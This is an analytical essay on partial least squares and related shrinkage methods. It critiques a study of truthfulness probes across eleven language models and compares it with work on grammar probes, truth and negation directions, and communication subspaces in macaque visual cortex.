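Like PLS, several other linear methods can be described as taking the least-squares weights and multiplying the part along each principal direction by some factor, which usually shrinks it.

| Method | Factor for a direction with variance λ | What the analyst chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 1 | Nothing |
| Principal component regression | 1 for high-variance directions, 0 for the rest | How many directions to keep |
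| Ridge regression | λ/(λ + μ) | The penalty μ |
| PLS | A polynomial in λ, fitted to the labels | The number of components |

*Linear discriminant analysis* makes the full correction at once. For two classes, it gives the same direction as a least-squares fit to labels of +1 and −1, which PLS also reaches once it has used all its components. Andries, Hagstrom and colleagues describe the same endpoint in *Regularization Strategies for Hyperplane Classifiers*, for classifiers that sort cancer patients by gene activity. In the ten-dimensional example, discriminant analysis has an AUC of 0.93 with unlimited data. With 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 examples per class, its AUC is 0.81, as shown in the last column of the earlier table.

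*Principal component regression* chooses its directions without using the labels. In the ten-dimensional example, it gets an AUC of 0.70 from one component and 0.93 from two. If we raise the variance of the eight useless coordinates from 1 to 3, they rank above the low-variance direction that separates the classes best. Principal component regression then stays at 0.70 until it includes the tenth component, while PLS still needs only two.

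Comparing methods by their number of components can make PLS look simpler than it is. On the ozone data, Krämer and Sugiyama found that PLS selected fewer components on average than principal component regression but used more degrees of freedom. At equal degrees of freedom, the two fitted the training data almost equally well. Ridge regression, the third method they tried, had a similar error on new data.

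Ridge regression adds a penalty μ to every variance, so it has no component count. With a very large penalty it gives the difference between the class means, like PLS with one component, and with no penalty it gives the least-squares weights. As μ falls from a very large value to zero, the AUC in the ten-dimensional example rises smoothly from 0.81 to 0.93, and at μ = 1 it is within 0.01 of the maximum. Ridge regression and PLS make the same correction here, but only PLS makes it in countable steps, so the count of 2 components depends on the method as much as on the data.

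None of these methods is best in general. Lu and colleagues compared them on simulated data with 1,000 examples and 1,500 predictors. The table shows the prediction error above the unavoidable noise.

| Simulated data | Ridge | Principal components | PLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions have equal variance | 1.27 | 1.56 | 1.38 |
| Four directions stand out, and two of them carry the signal | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
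| Variance falls off steeply from one direction to the next | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.99 |

PLS did best when the signal lay in a few prominent directions, partly because its factors can exceed 1 and so strengthen a direction instead of shrinking it. It did worst when the variances covered a wide range, which a low-degree polynomial fits poorly. This agrees with del Val and colleagues, who found that PLS suits data whose variances cluster around a few values, while principal component regression suits data with a few dominant directions. A sweep could therefore peak at different component counts, and with different scores, in two layers that are equally informative about a label but spread their remaining variance differently.

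### When PLS finds the true directions

The most detailed theory of whether PLS recovers real directions concerns a different use of the method, in which researchers look for patterns shared by two large tables of measurements on the same subjects, such as gene activity and protein levels in the same patients. *High-Dimensional Partial Least Squares* (Léger and Chatelain, 2025) analyses this case when the numbers of subjects and of measurements in both tables are all large. It studies a form of PLS that extracts all components at once from the table of covariances between the two sets of measurements.

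They find that a shared pattern must exceed a sharp threshold of strength to produce a component that stands out from the noise. Below that threshold, no component reveals the pattern. Whenever separate principal component analyses of the two tables detect all the shared patterns, PLS detects them too, with a wider margin over the noise. *Spectral Thresholds in Correlated Spiked Models* (2025) independently derives limits of this kind for PLS.

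Even above the threshold, the components are not a reliable list of shared patterns. Léger and Chatelain identify three problems:

- A strong pattern found in only one table can produce a component of its own, although the tables don't share it.
- A single pattern that the tables share imperfectly can produce two components, so that the count comes out too high.
- The directions that PLS finds are generally tilted away from the true ones, and adding subjects does not remove the tilt if the number of measurements grows in proportion.

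These results don't carry over directly to a probe for correctness, and Léger and Chatelain explicitly exclude the case of a single outcome. With one label, the table of covariances shrinks to the single list b, so their version of PLS could return only one component. The later components in a sweep come from the repeated subtraction in step 4.

For a single outcome, *A non-asymptotic upper bound in prediction for the PLS estimator* (2024) bounds the prediction error for samples of any size. It also identifies when the signal is too weak, relative to the noise, for the bound to guarantee a useful prediction. As with the shifted clouds, the first component of a two-class probe gets less accurate as labels become scarcer, with no sharp threshold. PLS computes each later component from what remains after removing the earlier ones, so errors in the first direction affect all the others.

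## The component sweeps on eleven language models

Cho and colleagues ran PLS sweeps on eleven language models. In every model, AUC peaked at between 2 and 8 components and was lower at 32. However, the position of the peak depends on details of the procedure, and a shortage of labelled examples can explain much of the drop in AUC.

### How the sweeps worked

The smallest model was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and the largest was Qwen2.5-14B, with 14 billion. The three GPT-2 models were trained only to predict text, while the other eight were also trained to follow instructions.

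For each TruthfulQA question, Cho and colleagues took a correct and an incorrect answer from the dataset. They ran the model on the question followed by each answer in turn and recorded the hidden state at the last token. For a question about the capital of Australia, for example, one run would end with "Canberra" and the other with "Sydney". Each question appears once with each label, so a classifier can't use the question's topic or difficulty to predict the label.

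The sweeps used five-fold cross-validation over questions, keeping both answers to a question in the same fold. Within each training set, the procedure standardised the coordinates, ran PLS with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 16 or 32 components, and trained a logistic regression on the PLS scores. Each model's sweep used the layer where probes worked best.

| Model | 1 component | 2 components | Best AUC | 32 components |
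|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.758 at 3 | 0.621 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.747 | 0.781 | 0.790 at 3 | 0.676 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.750 | 0.784 | 0.791 at 3 | 0.673 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.847 | 0.886 | 0.895 at 4 | 0.813 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.814 | 0.848 | 0.873 at 8 | 0.810 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.817 | 0.846 | 0.861 at 3 | 0.751 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.887 | 0.914 | 0.919 at 5 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.828 | 0.882 | 0.896 at 5 | 0.843 |
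| Mistral-7B | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.902 at 4 and 5 | 0.849 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.895 | 0.931 | 0.931 at 2 | 0.890 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.951 at 2 to 4 | 0.939 |

The first version of the paper covered nine of these models and reported that they reached their best AUC with 3 to 8 components. Cho and colleagues then added Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, which both reached their best AUC with 2 components, so the range became 2 to 8.

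With one component, the AUC is on average 0.043 below its best value, and adding a second component raises it by 0.034. With 32 components, nine of the eleven models do worse than with one. The AUC falls from its peak by 0.11 to 0.14 in the GPT-2 models but by only 0.012 in Qwen2.5-14B, which is less than the variation between test groups in that model.

### How stable the peak is

The AUC changes so little near its peak that small changes in procedure can move the peak. Cho and colleagues ran a second sweep on Qwen2-7B, using layer 20 for four datasets. The three new ones were SciQ (science questions), FEVER (factual claims to verify) and CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning).

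| Dataset | 1 component | Best AUC | 32 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.842 | 0.929 at 12 | 0.892 |
| SciQ | 0.963 | 0.967 at 3 | 0.942 |
| FEVER | 0.948 | 0.963 at 5 | 0.948 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.902 | 0.914 at 2 | 0.851 |

With the same model and questions, the TruthfulQA peak moved from 5 components in the first sweep to 12 in the second. The first sweep did not try 12, but its AUC dropped slightly between 5 and 8 components, while in the second sweep it was still rising. On the other three datasets, the best number of components raised AUC by only 0.004 to 0.015 over a single component.

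Cho and colleagues consider the peak at 12 components consistent with their range of 2 to 8, because the AUC at 8 was within one standard deviation (across test groups) of the AUC at 12. That tolerance is reasonable, but it should apply to the main sweep too. The smallest number of components with an AUC within one standard deviation of the best is 2 for ten of the eleven models and 3 for Qwen2-7B. The spread from 2 to 8 is therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

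The first version of the paper suggested that the peak reflects a few independent features, such as whether the model retrieved the right fact and whether the answer is coherent. The number of PLS components can't support this because, as the previous section showed, PLS can need several components to find one direction, and it can also combine a thousand separate signals into one component.

### Classifying by class means

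On the nine original models, Cho and colleagues also compared several classifiers, each using eight PLS components. The simplest assigns an answer to the class whose mean is nearer. Its AUC was within 0.02 of the trained linear probe's on every model, and it matched or beat the probe on all but Llama-3.2-3B. A support vector machine with curved boundaries did worse than the linear probe on all nine. Cho and colleagues conclude that correct and incorrect answers differ mainly in their means.

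The comparison depends on PLS more than it appears to, because PLS corrects for much of the noise before the class-mean rule is applied. In the ten-dimensional example from the previous section, the class-mean rule has an AUC of 0.81 on the original coordinates but 0.90 on the two PLS scores, close to the 0.93 of the best linear classifier. If the classes differed only in spread, like the nested clouds, PLS would not select for the directions that distinguish them, so none of the classifiers could recover the difference.

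Cho and colleagues therefore tried the class-mean rule on the full hidden state, with each coordinate standardised. The AUC was between 0.72 and 0.91, and using eight PLS components instead raised it by 0.057 on average. They take this as evidence that the mean shift is present in the hidden states and not created by PLS.

The conclusion is right, but the test repeats an earlier one. The first PLS direction is the direction between the class means, so the class-mean rule on the full hidden state should perform the same as one-component PLS. The paper's figures for the two agree to three decimal places in all nine models. The gain of 0.057 therefore comes from the next seven components, mostly because they correct for noise.

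Standardising matters a great deal. Without it, the class-mean rule had an AUC of 0.47 on GPT-2, slightly worse than guessing, because a few coordinates with very large values dominated the result.

*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also finds that class means do well on full hidden states without being the best choice. Among its probes for separating true statements from false ones, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine were the most accurate. Class-mean probes were reasonably accurate, and small neural networks did worse than the two leading linear methods.

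#### Testing for more complicated shapes

If correct answers formed several clusters, one mean would describe them poorly. Cho and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-7B by splitting each class into clusters and assigning each answer to the nearest cluster mean. The AUC fell from 0.913 with one mean per class to 0.886 with two and 0.897 with three. They infer that each class forms a single, roughly Gaussian cluster.

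The result makes large, well-separated clusters unlikely within the eight dimensions, but relevant clusters could still exist. The clustering method divides a class along its widest variation, which may be unrelated to correctness, and PLS may have removed the relevant clusters beforehand. In the earlier example of ten subjects, each with its own direction for correctness, PLS would keep the average of the ten directions and discard most of the differences between subjects.

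Allowing each class its own covariance raised the AUC to 0.921, compared with 0.910 for logistic regression. The classes may therefore differ slightly in shape as well as in their means, but the gain is well within the variation between test groups.

### Why linear discriminant analysis failed

On full hidden states, linear discriminant analysis did worse than a single PLS component in all nine models, even though it should improve on the class-mean rule by accounting for noise and correlations.

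| Model | Coordinates | Discriminant analysis | One PLS component |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.549 | 0.719 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 0.613 | 0.746 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 0.765 | 0.864 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 0.842 | 0.910 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3,584 | 0.840 | 0.842 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 0.805 | 0.871 |

Cho and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that discriminant analysis produces only one direction for two classes, so it can't express a structure with several dimensions. But one PLS component is also a single direction, as they note, and so is any two-class linear probe.

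The paper's second explanation is that discriminant analysis is sensitive to differences between the covariances of the two classes. If so, it should also do poorly after PLS, unless the differences lie entirely in the directions that PLS discards. But within eight PLS dimensions on Qwen2-7B, it had an AUC of 0.913, the same as the class-mean rule.

A third explanation fits better, which is that Cho and colleagues had too few examples to fit discriminant analysis reliably on all the coordinates. The method has to estimate the variance of every coordinate and the covariance of every pair. That means 295,296 estimates for GPT-2's 768 coordinates and 36 for eight PLS dimensions, from datasets of only 640 to 1,280 examples each.

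The problem is worst when there are about as many examples as coordinates. Some directions then appear, by chance, to have almost no variance. Discriminant analysis treats them as nearly free of noise and gives them very large weights. With fewer examples than coordinates, many directions have an estimated variance of zero. The usual method ignores these directions, and the smallest remaining variances are further from zero, so performance partly recovers.

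*High Dimensional Binary Classification under Label Shift* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) derives a formula for the resulting error. The table applies it to two Gaussian classes in 1,000 dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction and means 3 apart. The best possible AUC is 0.98.

| Training examples, both classes together | Class means | Discriminant analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
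| 1,100 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 500 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

Discriminant analysis does better with 500 examples than with 1,100. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) calls this effect peaking, after the peak in the error, and notes that researchers first observed it in this method. It is an early case of what machine learning researchers now call double descent.

The classes in this table have identical covariances, so the failure doesn't require the covariances to differ. The explanation also predicts that the failure should be worst in language models with about as many coordinates as there were examples. The three GPT-2 models, with between 768 and 1,280 coordinates, are in this range. Discriminant analysis fell short of one PLS component by 0.13 to 0.17 in these models, but by 0.07 in Llama-3.2-3B and almost nothing in Qwen2-7B. Mistral-7B, the widest of the nine, is a slight exception, with a shortfall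 of 0.07.

A direct test would be to add a constant to every estimated variance, which prevents the enormous weights. If the shortfall then disappeared, that would show that unstable estimates had caused it.

### What the fall beyond the peak shows

Cho and colleagues interpret the fall after the peak as evidence that the later directions contain no useful information about correctness. But we would also expect this fall from semi-convergence, which can occur even when the added directions are informative. The failure of discriminant analysis suggests this explanation, because PLS approaches the same weights as it adds components. On GPT-2, the AUC was 0.758 with 3 components, 0.621 with 32, and 0.549 with discriminant analysis. In all nine models, discriminant analysis scored below PLS with 32 components, although the figures come from separate runs.

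One way to separate the two readings is to use all the directions but penalise large weights, as Cho and colleagues' standard probe does. This probe is a logistic regression on the full hidden state. On the nine original models, it scored higher than the best PLS setting in the sweep, with AUCs of 0.80 against 0.758 on GPT-2 and 0.97 against 0.919 on Llama-3.2-3B. Small differences between the paper's tables are unreliable, because its AUCs for linear probes on GPT-2 range from 0.73 to 0.80. But even the lowest of these is far above the 0.621 that PLS reached with 32 components.

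The fall also depends on the method used to choose the directions. With alignment search, which a later section explains, the AUC at 32 directions was at most 0.034 below its best in the five models tested. In the PLS sweep, the AUC fell by 0.038 to 0.137 on the same models.

More labels would probably also have helped. On Qwen2-7B, Cho and colleagues fitted eight PLS components to small sets of labelled answers and classified by class means. The AUC was 0.64 with 10 labels, 0.83 with 50, 0.89 with 200 and 0.91 with 400, so it was still rising slightly at 400. They kept the number of components fixed, so this experiment can't show whether more labels would move the peak.

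None of this proves that the later directions contain information about correctness. They may contain very little, which would fit the small gains after the second component. Measuring how much they contain requires other tests, such as the erasure experiments in a later section.

### Checks on the choice of settings

Cho and colleagues chose the layer and the number of components by their AUC on held-out questions, then reported the AUC on those same questions. Picking the highest of several scores can make a method look better than it is, so they checked for this with nested cross-validation. They divided the training set again to choose the number of components, and used the held-out questions only to score that choice.

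The nested AUC was 0.905 for Qwen2-7B and 0.788 for GPT-2 Large. The peaks of the main sweep were close to these figures, at 0.896 and 0.791, so the reported AUCs seem trustworthy. Cho and colleagues also concluded that selection had not inflated their results, but they compared the nested figures with PLS fixed at eight components, which scored 0.910 and 0.761. That is the wrong comparison, because nobody chose the fixed setting as the best of several.

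The number of components is less certain. The nested procedure usually chose 5 to 8, whereas GPT-2 Large peaked at 3 in the main sweep. The procedure also split the training set again without keeping the two answers to each question together, which may have affected its choice.

### Answer length and wording

A probe might detect how an answer is written instead of whether it is correct. Cho and colleagues first ruled out length. A classifier using only answer length had an AUC of 0.54, and matching correct and incorrect answers for length lowered the probe's AUC by 1.3 percent.

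They then tested paraphrases on Qwen2-7B. Each answer appeared in its original form and with each of four openings added, such as "The answer is:" and "Simply put,". The hidden states varied 17 times as much between correct and incorrect answers as between versions of the same answer. A probe trained on the original answers had an AUC of 0.926 on all five versions of answers to new questions.

These versions never change the wording of the answer itself, so they are not really paraphrases. If correct answers contain the word "not" more often, they still do after someone adds "Simply put," in front. The experiment shows that the probe still works with a new opening, but it can't rule out that the probe relies on style.

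In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) classified 790 pairs of TruthfulQA answers from six stylistic features, without using the questions or a language model. The features covered negation, hedging, length, word length and repetition. The classifier had an AUC of 0.715, almost the same as the 0.718 of one PLS component on GPT-2.

Most of this came from negation. According to the *Judging by the Cover* project page, 25 percent of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the false ones. Removing the negation features reduced the AUC to 0.592, while removing the word count lowered it by only 0.005, so controlling for length leaves the main cue in place. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) had already reported a similar weakness in the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, where a simple decision tree could reach 79.6 percent accuracy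 with the question hidden.

The matching AUCs don't prove that GPT-2's first component measures negation. As Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge, negation is also partly a legitimate clue, because the questions are about misconceptions and the truthful reply is often "no". The larger models reach AUCs above 0.9, which the six features can't explain. Even so, some PLS components may capture how people wrote the TruthfulQA answers, so the number of components partly reflects the dataset.

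Repeating the sweep on data with fewer such cues would help. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tried to predict truth from wording alone on the datasets of simple true and false statements that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023. Accuracy was close to chance on most of them. In one test, a wording classifier trained on number comparisons classified 49 percent of Spanish–English translations correctly, while probes on the hidden states of models with 13 and 70 billion parameters classified 97 percent correctly.

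In the main experiments, the models read answers that people had written. Cho and colleagues also tested Qwen2-7B on its own answers to CommonsenseQA, where the model picks a letter, so nobody has to judge free text. With five PLS components, the class-mean rule had an AUC of 0.957 on supplied answers but only 0.688 on the model's own. The sweeps may therefore be a poor guide to how many components a detector of a model's own mistakes would need.

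### Comparing 2 to 8 with 8 to 12

Cho and colleagues contrast the 2 to 8 components with an intrinsic dimension of 8 to 12 at the best layers. Both ranges include 8, and the peak on Qwen2-7B, at 12 components, is equal to the top of the intrinsic range. In the three GPT-2 models, the peak was at 3 components, and the intrinsic dimension at the final layer was about three to four times as large.

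The paper's phrase "an order of magnitude smaller" doesn't fit these numbers, since even the most favourable pairing, 12 against 2, differs only by a factor of six. The phrase makes more sense as a comparison with the ambient dimension, but it understates that difference. The ambient dimension ranges from 768 in GPT-2 to 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B, and in every model it is at least 190 times the number of components at the peak.

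A larger problem is that the two methods count different things. Intrinsic dimension describes small, possibly curved neighbourhoods without using labels, while each PLS component is a step, fitted using labels, towards one straight direction across the whole dataset.

The PLS count can even exceed the intrinsic dimension. For example, the winding curve from the section on intrinsic dimension would still have intrinsic dimension 1 if each of its 50 waves had a different height. But if the label were positive on one short arc of that curve and negative elsewhere, PLS would need 50 components to reach the best linear fit, even with unlimited data.

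We therefore can't subtract one figure from the other and treat the remainder as dimensions unrelated to correctness. Most of the structure in the hidden states may well be unrelated to correctness, as the first version of the paper inferred from the gap, but these two ranges don't establish that.

A fairer comparison would use the same kind of count for the data and the classifier, with the same layer and examples. One option is to count straight directions for both, using the number of principal components needed for 95 percent of the variance as the count for the data. In Anderson's study of two Llama models, that number was in the hundreds. If TruthfulQA answers behave similarly, the data would span hundreds of directions while the classifier used a handful, a much wider gap than Cho and colleagues report. The size of that gap would depend on the 95 percent cut-off.

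We could also compare how many directions each method needs for the same task. We would train probes on the leading principal components and on the leading PLS components, then count how many of each bring the AUC within, say, 0.01 of its best. Both counts would then measure the directions needed to predict correctness, and the difference between them would show how much the labels help in choosing directions.

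To find out whether correctness is unusual, we would have to repeat the PLS sweep on the same hidden states with other labels, such as the question's topic or whether the answer contains a negation. The best PLS fit also used only 2 to 5 components in Lu and colleagues' simulations, which involved no language model. If performance peaked at 2 to 8 components for most labels, that range would reflect PLS and the size of the dataset more than how language models represent correctness.

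## Low-dimensional task subspaces in other models and in brains

Researchers using other methods have also found that a task can depend on far fewer directions than the data span. Some of them applied the same method to a meaningful target and to a matched alternative, a comparison that the eleven-model study lacks. The best evidence comes from studies of grammar in language models and of signals between areas of the visual cortex. Published counts of the dimensions that represent truth range from one to three, depending largely on which statements the researchers included.

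### Grammatical and arbitrary labels

Hernandez and Andreas studied ELMo and BERT, two early language models with hidden states of 1,024 and 768 numbers. The first task was to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as "plural noun". The second was to name the grammatical relation between two linked words, also from 45 options. The third was to find the links themselves, for example that "big" depends on "dogs" in "big dogs bark".

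To approximate the smallest subspace sufficient for each task, they looked for the lowest-dimensional projection that kept a neural-network probe within 5 percentage points of its best accuracy. They tried every size from 1 to 32 dimensions, then 64, 128 and so on.

They also ran each task with arbitrary labels, following a 2019 proposal by John Hewitt and Percy Liang. In the part-of-speech version, they gave each word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. The ranges below cover all the layers they tested in both models.

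| Task | Dimensions for real labels | Dimensions for arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 4–10 | 26–256 |
| Type of grammatical relation | 3–6 | 24–512 |
| Which words are linked | 11–21 | 7–23 |

A linear classifier for 45 classes can depend on up to 44 directions, while one for "correct" and "incorrect" can depend on only one. So a low count for part of speech tells us about the hidden states and doesn't follow from the number of classes. Most of the arbitrary labels needed 64 dimensions or more with the same hidden states, kind of probe and tolerance, so the method doesn't return small numbers for every 45-way label. Cho and colleagues' PLS sweep had no such control.

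The arbitrary labels are hard because two words with similar grammar and meaning usually get unrelated tags, so the probe has to tell individual words apart, and a language has tens of thousands of them. The contrast therefore shows that real tags match how the models already arrange words. Labels based on topic might do equally well.

Five directions can separate 45 classes, and even 2 can be enough. If the class means lie evenly around a circle and the classes are compact, a linear classifier can score each class by how far a hidden state lies in the direction of its mean, then pick the class with the highest score. The tolerance also helps, because a projection could confuse all of the rarest tags as long as they make up less than 5 percent of the words.

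When Hernandez and Andreas replaced the neural network with a linear classifier and kept the same number of dimensions, accuracy hardly changed on part of speech and fell by up to 10 points on links between words. It fell much more on the arbitrary labels for grammatical relations, from 47 to 22 percent in BERT's first set of word vectors.

The dimension counts are misleading without the probe accuracies. In BERT's last layer, the probe needed only 24 dimensions for the arbitrary relation labels, but it was right 20 percent of the time, so there was little accuracy to preserve. In an untrained BERT, the probe needed a single dimension for these labels because it learned almost nothing.

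The third task is the exception. In BERT, the real links needed 13 to 20 dimensions and the arbitrary ones only 7 to 12, with accuracies of 65 to 80 percent. Hernandez and Andreas suggest that this control was too easy, since it had only three labels and the neural network could have memorised each word's label. Correctness has only two labels, and an arbitrary two-way split of the data might also need few dimensions, so a low count for correctness would mean little without a control.

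### Few neurons or many

Researchers often call the individual coordinates of a hidden state neurons. A direction can mix hundreds of them, so a five-dimensional subspace could involve five neurons or all 768. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) looked for small sets of neurons that encode grammatical attributes of words in 36 languages. Their probe fits a Gaussian to the hidden states for each value of an attribute. Leaving some coordinates out of a Gaussian gives another Gaussian, so they could test any set of neurons without training a new probe. They found that a few neurons reliably encode most attributes. The information was more concentrated in fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, than in BERT.

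Hernandez and Andreas came to a different conclusion. With a ten-dimensional probe, they set BERT's coordinates to zero one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal hurt performance least. For part of speech, they could reduce the 768 coordinates to 512 without significantly reducing accuracy. For grammatical relations, accuracy started to fall almost immediately in some layers.

The two results are compatible. Suppose 100 neurons each carry the same signal with independent noise. A probe trained on all of them spreads its weight across them to average out the noise, so it loses accuracy as neurons are removed, but a probe fitted to only the best five might still do well. Hernandez and Andreas didn't refit their probe after removing coordinates, and they describe their counts as upper bounds. They also required nearly full accuracy on 45 tags, whereas a single attribute such as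 number or tense has only a few values. Finding a small set of neurons that is good enough doesn't show that the other neurons lack the information.

### Truth and negation

A probe for whether statements are true can fail when the statements contain the word "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, traced this failure to a second direction. They collected true and false statements on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements, and added a negated version of each. Their main model was the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers. They recorded the state at the final full stop in layer 12 and approximated it as

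hidden state ≈ average for the topic and polarity + τ·G + τ·p·P

Here τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the polarity p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. G and P are directions fitted to the data. G points from false to true whether or not the statement is negated. P does the same for affirmative statements, but with negated ones it points the opposite way, towards the false statements.

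This misleads a probe trained only on affirmative statements. If G is (1, 0) and P is (0, 2), the probe uses the direction from the average of the false statements to the average of the true ones, which is a multiple of (1, 2).

| Statement | True? | Position | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal is in India | Yes | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Bhopal is in France | No | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Bhopal is not in India | No | (−1, 2) | 3 |
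| Bhopal is not in France | Yes | (1, −2) | −3 |

The probe gets every negated statement wrong because the second coordinate is positive whenever the claim without "not" is true. The probe has learned mostly whether Bhopal and the named country belong together.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found almost exactly this reversal in the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction had an AUC of 0.954 on the negated statements.

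The reversal also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative facts had an AUC near zero on the negated facts in layers 4 to 10, but transferred well in the middle layers. A plausible explanation is that early layers represent whether the subject and the claim match, and later layers combine this with the "not".

#### One, two or three dimensions

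One direction, G, is enough to classify both affirmative and negated statements. P adds information for a classifier that also takes into account whether a statement is negated, and Bürger and colleagues note that using both directions could raise accuracy. Polarity has its own direction, but their formula absorbs it into the averages. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) instead keeps polarity in and reports three perpendicular directions in Llama-2, one each for the truth of the statement, the truth of the claim without "not", and polarity. Three is the maximum for this design because the averages of four groups can differ along at most three directions.

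Bürger and colleagues found evidence for two dimensions by comparing topics. For each topic and polarity, they averaged the activations for true and false statements separately and subtracted the overall average. With six topics and two polarities, the results could have spanned 12 dimensions. Two principal components accounted for more than 60 percent of the variance, and these closely matched G and P. They found no prominent third component when they added statements joined by "and" or "or".

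The two components still leave out up to 40 percent of the variance between these averages. After the researchers removed G and P from the hidden states, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. They attribute this to features that track truth only within one topic. The topics therefore share two prominent directions, but more than two directions carry some information about truth. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) also finds several perpendicular directions that affect a model's yes-or-no answers about whether statements are true.

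Bürger and colleagues built a detector from the shared directions, using only the position along G and along a direction for polarity. On new topics it was 94 percent accurate, about the same as logistic regression on the full hidden state. On lies and honest replies that the model produced in role-play scenarios, the detector was right 95 percent of the time and logistic regression 79 percent. This test used only 104 replies, and slides for *Truth is Universal* give 93.8 percent rather than 95 for the detector.

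Vicidomini argues that truth takes up more dimensions when a model doesn't know the facts. As evidence, the paper compares a single direction, found without labels except to decide which end means "true", with a linear probe on the full hidden state. On 250 pairs of statements, the probe's AUC was higher in all 14 models tested, by 0.007 to 0.150.

But a two-class linear probe also depends on a single direction, so the gap shows that the first method doesn't find the best direction, not that truth needs more than one. The gap is also only weakly linked to knowledge. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B reproduced slightly fewer facts than the base version (34 percent against 36), yet its gap was much smaller (0.007 against 0.098).

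Researchers have also begun to study why a model would develop such a direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a minimal transformer with one attention layer. In its training data, the "true" attribute of a subject is the one that usually appears with it. The model still learned a linear separation between true and false, so this separation can arise from the statistics of text alone.

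### How similar are the probes?

Another way to count dimensions is to train several probes and see how many directions their weights span. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compares probes for "is true" and "is false" in 16 models. The effective rank of the two probes would be 1 if they pointed in exactly opposite directions, since they would lie on one line, and 2 if they were perpendicular. It was 1.73 for one type of probe and 1.93 for another that generalised better.

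Truth and falsehood are therefore not simply opposite ends of one line for these probes. This is partly because the design includes a third class for statements that are neither. If the averages of the three classes form an equilateral triangle, the directions from its centre to "true" and "false" are 120 degrees apart, rather than the 180 degrees of exact opposites.

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the outputs of attention layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to detect 55 kinds of harmful request, such as employment scams and racial hatred. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95 percent of the total squared length of the 55 probes' weight vectors, so a typical probe was within about 13 degrees of that direction.

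This finding is about the rank of the probes. Each probe compared 10 harmful prompts of one kind with the same 10 ordinary prompts. Any general difference between those ordinary prompts and harmful ones, including style, would shift all 55 probes toward the same direction. None of the probes had to distinguish scams from racial hatred, so doing that could still take many other directions.

### Signals between visual areas

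Neuroscientists can record around a hundred neurons at once, so the activity at each moment is a vector much like a hidden state. In *Cortical Areas Interact through a Communication Subspace*, Semedo and colleagues (2019) asked how many directions of activity in visual area V1 are needed to predict activity in V2, the next area of the visual cortex.

In the experiment that Semedo (2018) describes in *Inter-area communication in the brain*, macaques saw the same striped patterns hundreds of times. The researchers subtracted the average response to each pattern, leaving the fluctuations from one viewing to the next. They then used 64 to 135 neurons in V1 to predict the fluctuations of about 22 neurons in V2. For comparison, they used the same source neurons to predict the fluctuations of other V1 neurons, matched to the V2 group in number and firing rate.

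Ordinary regression gives each target neuron its own direction in the source activity, so 22 targets could require 22 directions. Reduced-rank regression restricts all these directions to a subspace of m dimensions (explained in Wu and Pillow's 2026 tutorial, *Reduced rank regression for neural communication*). The researchers increased m until the predictions were as good as those of ordinary regression. The table shows averages over 40 sets of recordings.

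| | Other V1 neurons | V2 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fluctuations predicted | 12.9% | 15.2% |
| Source directions needed | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Dimension of the target activity | 3.7 | 5.0 |

V2 activity was about as predictable as V1 activity, but predicting it took fewer source directions. V2 activity had the higher dimension (last row), so the difference can't be explained by V2 activity being less varied. Dimension was measured here by factor analysis, a relative of PCA that counts only variation shared among neurons. Semedo and colleagues call the few directions that predict V2 a communication subspace. Activity along the other directions can vary without visibly affecting the recorded V2 neurons. Byron Yu, who co-led the study, suggests in the Simons Foundation's *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another* (2019) that V1 may have a separate subspace for each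 area it sends signals to.

This comparison is fairer than comparing 2 to 8 PLS components with an intrinsic dimension of 8 to 12, because 2.2 and 3.5 are both counts of linear directions in the same source activity, found by the same regression from the same viewings. The targets also consist of many neurons, so the regression isn't limited to one direction in advance.

The difference between the two counts is more reliable than the counts themselves. With 100 viewings of a pattern, Semedo could detect only one direction for either target. Both counts rose as the number of viewings approached the full 400, and the difference between them widened. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* presents a recent mathematical model of these circuits that also produces fewer dimensions between V1 and V2 than within V1. In the model, the counts depend on how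 many neurons one samples.

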